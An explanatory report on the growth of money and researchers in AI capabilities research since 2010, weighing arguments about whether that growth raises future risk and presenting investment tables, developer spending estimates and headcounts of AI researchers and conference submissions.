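# The growth of money and people in AI capabilities research since 2010, and its effect on future risk

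## The argument that a larger field means more risk

Capabilities research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Investment in this work and the number of researchers doing it have grown since the early 2010s, and steeply since 2020. Some AI forecasters argue that this growth raises the risk of serious harm in later years, from large accidents and misuse to a loss of human control over AI systems. They reason that a larger field finds more new techniques (reusable methods of building or training AI systems) in more places, and that some of those techniques will be dangerous.

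Forecasters care about the size of the field because it affects both when powerful AI arrives and who builds it. *AMA* (Cotra, 2021) illustrates the effect on dates. It is a question-and-answer session held a few months after Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft forecast. In her example, one forecaster only guesses how spending on AI will develop, while another reasons that early AI systems will earn revenue and that companies will reinvest it in research, so powerful AI will come sooner. Cotra was explaining how forecasters come to disagree, and did not claim there that a larger field is more dangerous. Who builds powerful AI matters even if the date of discovery stays the same, because a dangerous technique poses a different problem in the hands of fifty organisations than in the hands of one cautious organisation.

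### What the research consists of

Capabilities research starts with an idea, such as a change to how a model processes text. Researchers train small models with and without the change and compare the results. If the change helps, they test it on larger models, because many improvements fade as models grow. Changes that still help go into the next big training run. This work takes skilled staff and compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Money buys both, so funding and headcount are the usual measures of the field's size.

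*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on whether today's systems can lead to human-level AI, gives a short list of techniques that mattered, from neural networks in the 1950s, through modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017 and reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022, to test-time compute in 2024. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, and test-time compute means letting a model work longer on a problem before it answers. Most research results are far smaller than these, and many cut the cost of training by only a few per cent.

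Safety research aims instead to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study what goes on inside them, and look for training methods that make them act as their developers intend.

Safety research and capabilities research overlap a good deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A developer can use this to make a model refuse harmful requests. The same method turned programs that only continued a text into chatbots that follow instructions, which is why it appears on a list of landmarks in capability. Some of the overlap is deliberate. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends speeding up chosen applications of AI to improve safety, for example by assembling datasets for automating alignment research,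 the part of safety research concerned with giving AI systems the right goals. A model that gets better at alignment research probably gets better at other research too.

A count of people by aim will not match a count by effect. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues classify progress by its effect on risk. They credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of speeding up progress that reduces risk and holding back progress that increases it. Effects are what matter in the end, but they are often unknown when the work begins, while aims are at least visible in job titles and grant descriptions.

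### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Money and people in capabilities research have grown greatly.
2. More money and more people yield more new techniques.
3. The techniques come from more independent places.
4. Some techniques raise the risk of serious harm, and a larger number of developers makes careless use likelier.
5. Safety work and oversight do not grow enough to cancel the effect.

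Anyone with good enough records can check how much the money and the number of people in AI capabilities research have grown. They can also use papers and product releases to trace where techniques came from.

Whether more research effort yields more techniques is also ultimately an empirical question, although estimating how much more involves theory. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* offers a simple model in which effective effort is min(R, P), the smaller of raw research effort (R) and the amount of effort that existing tools and organisations can divide up, coordinate and recombine (P). New researchers help only until R reaches P. After that, they add nothing until somebody finds a better way to coordinate them. Epoch AI's example of such an advance is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on one project. The model's abrupt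 limit is surely too neat, since real organisations slow down gradually, but it shows how the field could grow greatly while the flow of techniques hardly changed.

The claim that some techniques raise risk is mostly theoretical, because it concerns methods nobody has found yet. Past techniques offer some guidance, and so do other industries in which many firms handled something hazardous. Premise 5 is only partly theoretical. Researchers can count safety staff and regulators, but how many would be enough depends on how hard the safety problem is, and experts disagree widely about that.

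An argument with five premises is open to the objection that the premises are unlikely to all be true. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the probability that all five were true would be about 3 per cent. In 2013, a commenter in the discussion under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* raised this objection to a related argument by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, giving none of its steps a probability above one half and the whole argument less than 1 per cent. Someone replied in the same thread that a critic can make almost anything look improbable, including things that have already happened, by dividing one path to it into many steps and leaving out the other paths.

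The argument needs only one of premises 2 and 3. If the field yields more techniques, dangerous ones may arrive sooner even if they all come from a handful of laboratories. Techniques also become harder to control if they come from more places, even at the old rate of discovery. With even odds for every premise, requiring only one of the two raises the total probability from 3 per cent to about 9, and also treating the growth of the field as certain raises it to about 19. These figures illustrate the argument's structure and are not estimates of the risk. A sceptic would probably do best to challenge premise 4 or 5, since the argument needs both of them in either case.

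### Faster progress, more sources, stronger competition

Growth in a research field, say from ten groups to a hundred, can have three effects that don't always occur together. People who discuss the growth of AI capabilities research often treat them as one.

One effect of a larger field is faster progress. Suppose each group independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding a certain dangerous technique. With ten groups, the chance that at least one finds it in a given year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. With a hundred groups, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, and the average wait falls from roughly ten years to a year and a half. This calculation overstates the rise because real groups read the same papers and chase the same leads. A participant in Cotra's session remarked that a topic such as efficient variants of the Transformer can be crowded, while anyone who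 picks an unusual application may be the only one working on it. If ninety new groups all join the crowded topic, they bring forward discoveries that would have been made anyway, but do less to speed up discoveries on other topics.

A larger field also gives each technique more sources, which reduces what any one group can prevent, even if nothing arrives sooner. Suppose that every group comes to know a technique and that each would independently hold it back with a probability of 95 per cent. The chance that all of them hold it back is about 60 per cent with ten groups and less than 1 per cent with a hundred.

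The number of groups that develop techniques can differ from the number that use them. Pilz, Heim and Brown find that a fall in the cost of training a model to a given level has two effects: an access effect, in which more actors can reach that level, and a performance effect, in which every actor gets more out of the same resources. The largest investors in compute can therefore still reach new capabilities first. If a hundred groups could build last year's best system but three of them made all the new discoveries, premise 3 would be false even though dangerous capabilities were spreading.

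Finally, stronger competition changes how developers behave. A group with a long lead can spend months testing a system before release. When ninety new rivals arrive, the nearest one is probably closer behind, and the group could lose its lead during those months. Currie (2026) models such a race in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* and finds that the teams may invest less in safety than a planner acting for society would choose. In the model, a larger lead improves the outcome, and a front-runner with a large enough lead can adopt the socially best level of safety and still win. The paper is a draft and uses no data, so it shows only that the mechanism is coherent.

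Each of the three can occur without the others. A laboratory that increases its budget tenfold may speed up progress without adding a source. Two laboratories with nearly equal capabilities can compete fiercely even if they are the only two. The remedies also differ. A cap on training compute mainly affects speed, whereas an agreement among developers on minimum testing affects competition.

### Early statements

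The argument seems to have no founding text. Its parts appeared in different places over about a decade. The text closest to an early statement of it is about the whole economy, and AI research was then a tiny part of that.

In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would give humanity a better chance of building safe AI, which he called friendly AI, before someone built unfriendly AI. He thought work on friendly AI was more mathematical and depended more on insights that build on one another, so most of it had to be done in sequence. Builders of unfriendly AI could cobble together many separate pieces. Unfriendly AI therefore "parallelizes better", meaning that more people can work on it at once, and he expected it to gain more from raw computing power too. He argued that faster growth would bring forward the deadline for building friendly AI by more than it shortened the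 work. He would rather have lived in a world where the deadline fell in 2055 than in one where it fell in 2035.

The argument depends on the difference between parallel and serial work. One commenter pointed out that if a slower economy leaves the proportions between the two kinds of work unchanged, it only delays the outcome, whichever outcome that is. Yudkowsky's argument holds against this objection only if equal growth helps one side more than the other. Ten times the staff might cut a divisible job from ten years to one, but might hardly speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the one before. Another commenter doubted that the contrast is so sharp, since institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial, and new areas of mathematics have opened up quickly as a result.

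*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, reaches the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each starting from ignorance, and that ought to favour serial work. This is a good reply to a worry about general prosperity, but it has much less force against a worry about the AI field, where the number of researchers has risen.

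Advocates of safety research have used the same reasoning. Woods and Ace argue for bringing more people into safety research because one of the newcomers might be a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter disputed that progress in a field tracks the number of people working in it. If numbers matter little, the growth in capabilities researchers is less alarming, but hiring more safety researchers is also a weaker response to it.

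Yudkowsky moved the emphasis to the number of developers in *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. In a later edition, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Over time, weaker actors with a smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build it. He claims that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped. He gives no data for the two years or the five actors, and these figures are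 less plausible than the general claim that more actors will gain the ability over time. That claim does not require the field to grow, since even a small field that kept publishing would eventually make AGI easier to build, but growth would speed up the process.

By then, many people who feared extinction from AI already accepted part of the practical conclusion. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) had the impression that they had mostly dismissed strategies for actively slowing AI progress, but that the milder rule of not actively speeding it up was popular.

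### The rival view

Others accept that the field has grown and that it finds more techniques, but deny that this makes the future more dangerous. They argue that early growth spreads progress over more years and uses up growth that would otherwise come later, at a worse moment. They fear an overhang, a stock of unused resources such as chips or money that someone could suddenly apply to AI, causing a jump in capability. A field that stayed small while computers improved would build up a large overhang, and the first group to notice it could make advances in one year that society needed ten years to prepare for.

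A version of this view appeared in 2013 in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One participant suggested that if Charles Babbage had completed his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, programming would have started far earlier, work on friendly AI would have followed sooner, and there would now be no hardware overhang to worry about. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* focused on the time between when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI and when those systems become strongly superhuman. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this interval could be worth about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future, and suggested that keeping the systems people build close to the limit of what is possible might help lengthen it.

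The two sides thus disagree about what would have happened without the added money and people of the early 2020s. This growth adds to the danger if later growth will be just as large regardless, but it may have given people more time to prepare if it replaced a sharper rise that was coming anyway.

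## How much money has gone into AI

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives yearly figures for corporate AI investment worldwide. The figures come from Quid, a firm that keeps a database of deals involving AI companies. The percentages are calculated from the totals.

| Year | Corporate AI investment (billions of dollars) | Change on the year before |
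|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.57 | |
| 2014 | 19.04 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.43 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.82 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.72 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.62 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.27 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.87 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.73 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.25 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.00 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.02 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.69 | +130% |

The yearly total grew fortyfold between 2013 and 2025, or about 36 per cent a year. It grew slightly faster before 2019 (39 per cent a year) than after (33 per cent). The 2020s look steeper because a similar growth rate applied to a much larger base. The yearly total rose by 89 billion dollars between 2013 and 2019, and by 478 billion between 2019 and 2025.

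### What the total counts

Quid records four kinds of deal. Private investment is money that venture capital funds, private equity funds and similar investors put into companies not listed on a stock exchange. Mergers and acquisitions are purchases of whole companies. In a minority-stake deal the buyer takes less than half of a company, and in a public offering a company sells shares on a stock exchange.

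Only part of this money can pay for research. A private funding round usually gives the company cash to spend on staff and compute. In an acquisition, the buyer pays the company's former owners, sometimes with its own shares, and the research budget may stay as it was. In 2025, private investment was 344.7 billion dollars (59 per cent of the total) and acquisitions were 214.4 billion (37 per cent). The series can also count the same company more than once. A start-up that raises one billion dollars and later sells for three billion adds four billion to the series.

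The record also omits research money that involves no deal. Google pays for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, largely from the profits of its other businesses. University budgets are missing too, and none of the four categories covers ordinary loans. Borrowing has become important because, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out, the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits and possibly more than they can raise from investors.

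The record also leaves out much state funding, especially in China. Chinese authorities set up guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return and serve the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put 184 billion dollars into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the 131.8 billion dollars of private AI investment Quid recorded in China from 2013 to 2025. In 2025 Quid found 285.9 billion dollars of private AI investment in the United States and only 12.4 billion in China. The real gap is probably smaller, but we can't tell from an estimate covering 24 years how much smaller it was in 2025.

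Totals also depend on which companies count as AI companies. Bain & Company's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at just over a quarter of the world's venture funding in 2025, up from 7 per cent in 2023. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, puts it at 53 per cent, up from about 27 per cent at the end of 2022, according to *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Such figures are more reliable for the direction of change than for the amount in any one year.

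### A peak, a slump and a second rise

Corporate AI investment grew 3.5-fold between 2019 and 2021, fell by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and then grew 2.9-fold by 2025. The peak and the slump had a lot to do with conditions that affected all young companies, but the second rise was mostly specific to AI.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to nearly zero. Low rates favour young companies because most of the profits investors hope for are far in the future. At 1 per cent, a profit of 100 million dollars expected in ten years is worth about 90 million today, and at 5 per cent it is worth about 61 million. Investors put large sums into start-ups of every kind, and CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) puts global venture funding in 2021 at 717.3 billion dollars, well above any of the next four years. Acquisitions made up 175.4 billion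 dollars of the AI total for 2021, more than private investment.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had raised them above 5 per cent by mid-2023. By CB Insights' count, venture funding fell to 289.7 billion dollars in 2023, 60 per cent below its 2021 level. Private investment in AI companies fell less, by 28 per cent, from 145.4 billion to 104.3 billion dollars. Acquisitions of AI companies fell by more than half, to 82.3 billion dollars, which accounts for 93 billion of the 160 billion dollar fall in total AI investment.

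The slump, in which the total fell by almost half between 2021 and 2023, is therefore a poor guide to what was happening in capabilities research. During those years OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and its more capable model GPT-4, in March 2023. A few companies developed large language models like these, on budgets that were still small compared with what investors had been paying for AI businesses in general. Anthropic, another developer, spent only 433 million dollars on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These budgets could grow several times over without making up for a fall in acquisitions.

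ChatGPT gave investors evidence that very large numbers of people would use systems like it, and that many would pay. OpenAI's revenue rose from 3.7 billion dollars in 2024 to 13.07 billion in 2025. Building better models required far more compute, so developers had reason to ask for unusually large sums. Private investment in AI companies more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, while total venture funding rose by only 62 per cent, according to CB Insights, and stayed well below its peak. These figures come from two databases that define deals differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

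Much of the new money went to companies in generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and computer code. Stanford HAI finds that private investment in these companies more than tripled in 2025, so they must account for at least 113 billion of the 193 billion dollars by which private AI investment grew that year. More companies received money, and the number funded for the first time rose 71 per cent to 3,499. The number of investments above a billion dollars rose faster, from 15 to 28. OpenAI announced a round of 40 billion dollars in March 2025, equal to about 12 per cent of the year's private investment in AI.

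### From AI investment to capabilities research

Private investment of 344.7 billion dollars in 2025 is a better measure for the argument about risk than the full 581.7 billion, but it still includes money for companies that apply existing AI to medicine, finance or marketing. Generative AI companies received 170.9 billion. Some of them mainly built products on top of models, including Anysphere, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor, which raised 2.3 billion dollars that November.

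Quid also sorts private investment by field. The category of AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received 143.2 billion dollars in 2025, more than four times as much as the next largest, data management and processing. It overlaps with generative AI, so the two sums cannot be added. Stanford HAI warns against treating the category as a precise measure of any one of its components. It can include both a company that rents out data centres and a laboratory that designs new training methods.

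Developers' own spending on research is a more direct measure. OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained audited figures in June 2026, and the Financial Times confirmed the main ones with people familiar with the matter in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. OpenAI spent 7.81 billion dollars on research and development in 2024, out of total costs of 12.48 billion, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* in Where's Your Ed At. In 2025 it spent 19.18 billion out of 34 billion, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). Its research spending grew by a factor of about 2.5 in one year, slightly more than worldwide corporate AI investment did.

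Developers use compute for research and for inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on compute for research and development and 1.8 billion on inference. The 5 billion includes a reported 3 billion for training. The other 2 billion is for research compute. OpenAI had reportedly recorded 1 billion for this in 2024, as part of a larger cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI doubled that figure by assuming the period was two years. The estimates draw on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which used projections for the last quarter.

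By 2025 research took roughly half of OpenAI's compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts that spending at 16.3 billion dollars for the year, so research took about 8 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft offer a rough check. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's 34 billion dollars of costs, including about 81 per cent of the 7.5 billion spent on delivering products. That leaves perhaps 10 or 11 billion dollars paid to Microsoft for other things. If most of it bought research compute, the estimate of 8 billion is about right or a little low.

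Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic rest on press reports of the company's results. In December 2025 Anthropic expected a loss of 5.2 billion dollars on revenue of 4.5 billion, which implies costs of 9.7 billion. Its gross margin was 40 per cent, so serving customers must have cost 60 per cent of revenue, or 2.7 billion. Epoch AI counts all 4.1 billion of reported training costs as research compute. The remaining 2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative.

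Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. MiniMax spent 142 million dollars on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, which was 45 per cent of its costs. Z.ai spent 183 million dollars in the first half of that year, or 59 per cent of its costs. Anthropic's share was about 42 per cent, but it spent far more money.

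Most of this compute goes into experiments and models that are never released, rather than the final training runs that produce released models (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The spending on experiments matters most for the claim that more money yields more techniques.

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent around 12 billion dollars on research compute in 2025, equal to about 2 per cent of worldwide corporate AI investment. Google and Meta do not publish separate figures for their AI laboratories, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly half of the compute available to the five largest developers in December 2025. The other three were Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. If they used their chips in a similar way, the five together spent something like 25 billion dollars on research compute that year.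 This is a crude extrapolation, since nobody outside these companies knows how they divide their chips, and it leaves out salaries, universities and hundreds of smaller companies. Even so, it suggests that research at the leading developers cost tens of billions of dollars in 2025, compared with close to 600 billion for all corporate AI investment.

Research budgets include some safety work, so they overstate spending on capabilities alone. But they understate the growth, because a dollar buys more computing power each year. OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much on compute in 2025 as in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Part of the gap exists because year-end figures include capacity that had been running for only a few weeks, but better chips must also have contributed.

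### Spending on data centres

The largest sums in AI go into data centres. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about 410 billion dollars on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about 725 billion in 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that such spending by the biggest cloud companies rose from 140.6 billion dollars in the last quarter of 2025 to 156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

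Most of this spending serves customers. Cloud companies rent their computers to other businesses, and Google and Meta also use AI chips to rank posts, videos and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used about half of that for research, as OpenAI did, their research took less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Research probably made up an even smaller share of capital spending, since the four companies also buy things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), part of the money also goes to power contracts, data-centre leases and the upkeep of existing systems.

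But chips that serve customers can also be used for research. A cloud company can rent the same chips to a bank one month and to an AI developer the next, and a developer can switch its own chips from customers to experiments at short notice. A large stock of data centres built for customers therefore makes it easier to expand research quickly, which is one reason people who worry about an overhang pay attention to capital spending.

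The accounts also record spending in different years. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 38 billion dollars up front and 0.9 billion a year to run. The owner's capital spending includes the 38 billion during construction. A developer that rents the centre pays for it over the following years, so its compute bill rises later.

When a supplier invests in its customer, the same money can be counted several times. Anthropic said that 15 billion dollars of the large funding round it announced in May 2026 came from earlier commitments by big cloud companies, including 5 billion from Amazon (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). Anthropic had also recently agreed to use up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic 5 billion dollars for shares, Anthropic spends that money renting Amazon's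 computers, and Amazon then spends it on more computers. AI investment, Anthropic's compute bill and Amazon's capital spending each rise by 5 billion. Adding the three figures gives 15 billion dollars, but Amazon has bought only 5 billion dollars' worth of computers.

A circular deal, in which a supplier provides some of the money a customer uses to buy its computers, can still expand capabilities research because researchers can use the computers. The supplier's funding makes the deal weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected customer.

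### The record year of 2026

Venture funding broke its previous records in 2026. Estimates for the first nine months are fairly close. CB Insights counted 698.3 billion dollars, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The data firm Crunchbase counted 679 billion, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026*, and the accounting firm KPMG counted 728.3 billion, according to Newmoney's *KPMG*. Third-quarter estimates differ proportionally more, from 159 billion dollars at Crunchbase to 187.2 billion at CB Insights. One reason is that each firm uses its own definition of a venture deal. CB Insights, for example, includes 2.2 billion dollars for Liverpool Football Club in its list of the quarter's largest European deals.

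AI companies received 495.5 billion dollars of CB Insights' total, 2.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025. OpenAI raised 132 billion dollars and Anthropic 95 billion, together 46 per cent of the money for AI. The number of AI deals fell by about a fifth. These totals are not comparable with the series in the table, because they leave out most acquisitions and public offerings, but they already exceed the 344.7 billion dollars of private investment that Quid recorded for all of 2025.

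AI funding fell from an average of about 196 billion dollars a quarter in the first half of the year to 103.3 billion in the third quarter, because OpenAI and Anthropic raised much less. OpenAI raised 10 billion dollars in the third quarter, after about 122 billion in the first half, and Anthropic was not among the third quarter's largest fundraisers. Funding for all other AI companies rose slightly, from an average of roughly 88 billion dollars a quarter in the first half to about 93 billion in the third quarter.

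The next-largest AI funding rounds of the third quarter still went to varied kinds of company. The data-management company Databricks raised 5 billion dollars, as did Safe Superintelligence, a neolab (a new company funded mainly to do AI research). Crusoe, which builds data centres, raised 3.9 billion, and the model developers Moonshot AI in China and Mistral AI in France raised 3.5 billion each. KPMG says investors have spread their money from models and platforms to data centres, chips and energy, as reported in udn's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*. If that continues, a smaller share of new AI investment will go directly to research.

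Young American companies across all industries raised 187.25 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than in the same months of 2021, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook in Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). The figures cover funding from the earliest rounds up to the fifth major one, known as Series E. The money came in about 4,700 deals, little more than half as many as in 2021. More money has therefore not meant more funded companies across the whole market, although the number of newly funded AI companies did rise in 2025.

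Developers' own spending has also kept growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion in the third quarter alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, citing documents filed for Anthropic's planned share sale, reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs rose by 14.4 billion dollars, or 329 per cent, over the first nine months of the year. This implies a total of about 18.8 billion, up from 4.4 billion a year earlier. None of these figures separates research from inference. It would be risky to assume the even split that OpenAI had in 2025, because research's share of its compute spending had already fallen from nearly three quarters in 2024 and could easily have fallen further as customers used the models more.

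Anthropic has also promised to spend about 895.4 billion dollars, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Such commitments cannot be added to yearly spending because most of the payments are still to come.

Customers now pay for a growing share of AI research. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 30 billion dollars at the start of 2026 to 105 billion in August. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in 16.96 billion dollars and made an operating loss of 567 million, so its customers covered almost all of its running costs, including research. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's costs were more than two and a half times its revenue. A fall in investment as large as that of 2022 and 2023 would still hurt developers that depend on new funding, but Anthropic could now pay for much of its research from revenue.

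## How many people do AI research

Nobody has taken a census of AI researchers. Official occupational statistics usually group them with other computer scientists. Companies rarely publish how many of their staff do research, and students do much of the work at universities. Estimates therefore rely on sources such as papers, online profiles, lists of contributors to a model, and job advertisements. They range from a few thousand people to several hundred thousand, mostly because they use different definitions of a researcher.

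### Authors and inventors

One approach is to count everyone who has publicly contributed to AI. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies these people by their research papers, datasets and new models. Zeki found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. The total for the 21 countries in the published chart is about 523,000. This method has an advantage over counting papers because someone who has written twenty papers is counted only once.

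The definition is broad, however, and includes people who may never work on making AI systems more capable in general, such as a hospital scientist who trains a model to read scans. Healthcare and bioinformatics is among the most common specialisms. About 42 per cent of the people Zeki found in the United States, or roughly 93,000, have a doctorate.

Zeki does not cover China. Papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, give some idea of how many people that leaves out. According to an analysis reported in 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, institutions in mainland China had a 43.7 per cent share of the papers ICLR accepted for 2026, and American institutions had 31.9 per cent. If China had as many authors and inventors per accepted paper as the United States, it would have about 300,000,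 and the total would rise above 800,000. This is only a rough guess, since one conference may be more popular in one country than in another.

### Workers who develop AI

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses job advertisements to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States had AI development jobs in March 2026. CSET's older definition, based on occupation alone, would give nearly 28 million.

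The older figure is so high because it includes people who use AI tools and people whose work AI might change, as well as people who build AI systems. Counts based on skills have a similar problem, since an advertisement for a business analyst may list some knowledge of machine learning as a requirement even though the job consists of making dashboards.

The CSET researchers therefore looked at what each job involved. Experts read 1,023 advertisements and marked 230 as AI development. The team then wrote more than 60 rules for recognising such jobs, used them to label 50,000 advertisements, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier labelled 94 per cent of advertisements for machine-learning engineers as AI development, but only 52 per cent of those for data scientists. To estimate the number of AI development workers, the researchers multiplied each occupation's percentage by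 the number of people employed in it.

This last step assumes that existing jobs have the same mix as new vacancies, which nobody has tested directly for AI. Because the field is growing, AI probably makes up a larger share of vacancies than of existing jobs, so 519,000 may be too high. The figure also includes engineers who deploy finished systems, along with some managers. For example, it counts a data engineer who keeps a bank's fraud detector running, though that engineer probably won't discover a new training method.

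The advertisements show the trend better. AI development jobs made up about 0.8 per cent of American job advertisements in 2025, compared with 0.3 per cent over the whole period since 2010. Their share dipped in 2023, when investment in AI was also at a low point.

### Staff of the frontier developers

The numbers are far smaller at the frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models or ones close to them. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. In November 2025, CBS News reported that Anthropic had more than 2,000. Both figures include employees who don't do research, such as salespeople and lawyers.

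Contributor lists give a closer count of research staff. The Chinese developer DeepSeek named about 200 people in its December 2024 report on its V3 model, and listed researchers and engineers separately from data annotators and business staff. Google named more than 3,000 people in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. They worked in several parts of the company as well as Google DeepMind, and many of them probably spent only part of their time on the model.

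These figures have different dates and definitions, so they do not give a reliable total, but they suggest that the leading developers employ thousands of researchers rather than hundreds of thousands. If the five largest developers spent about 25 billion dollars on research compute in 2025 and had 10,000 researchers between them, they spent 2.5 million dollars per researcher. A university group with a few shared chips can't run the same experiments, even if its members are just as able. The total number of researchers could therefore double without much change in the number who can test ideas on large models.

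### Papers and conferences

None of these headcounts goes back far enough to show how quickly the field has grown, but records of papers and conferences go back further. Besides ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

The publication counts are from Stanford HAI and cover English-language AI papers in computer science. NeurIPS attendance figures are from NeurIPS (2025), and its submission counts are from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML's attendance figures and latest submission count are from ICML (2026), and its 2015 submission count is from Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning*. The early ICLR figure is from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics,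 and the latest is from ICLR. The growth rates are calculated from these figures.

| Measure | Early figure | Latest figure | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 2.5-fold | 9% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3-fold | 18% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 1,994 (2013) | 26,382 (2025) | 13-fold | 24% |
| ICML attendance | 2,429 (2017) | 22,789 (2026) | 9-fold | 28% |
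| ICML submissions | 1,037 (2015) | 24,661 (2026) | 24-fold | 33% |
| ICLR submissions | 67 (2013) | 19,525 (2026) | 291-fold | 55% |

Submissions have grown especially fast in the last two years. ICLR received 1,013 papers in 2018, 11,672 in 2025, and 67 per cent more than that in 2026. ICML submissions rose from 9,653 in 2024 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*) to 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*), and then doubled.

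### Why the growth rates differ so much

ICLR submissions have grown more than a hundred times as much as AI publications, partly because the comparison uses different years. By 2024, when the publication series ends, ICLR submissions had grown 109-fold, still 43 times as much as publications. The gap is also large because ICLR was new in 2013, so its 67 submissions reflected the size of a new conference rather than that of the field.

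The number of papers submitted to a conference depends on how many researchers there are, how many papers each writes, what share of those papers they send there, and how often they resubmit rejected papers. These factors multiply, so if there were five times as many researchers, and each wrote twice as many papers and sent the conference ten times the former share of them, submissions would grow a hundredfold.

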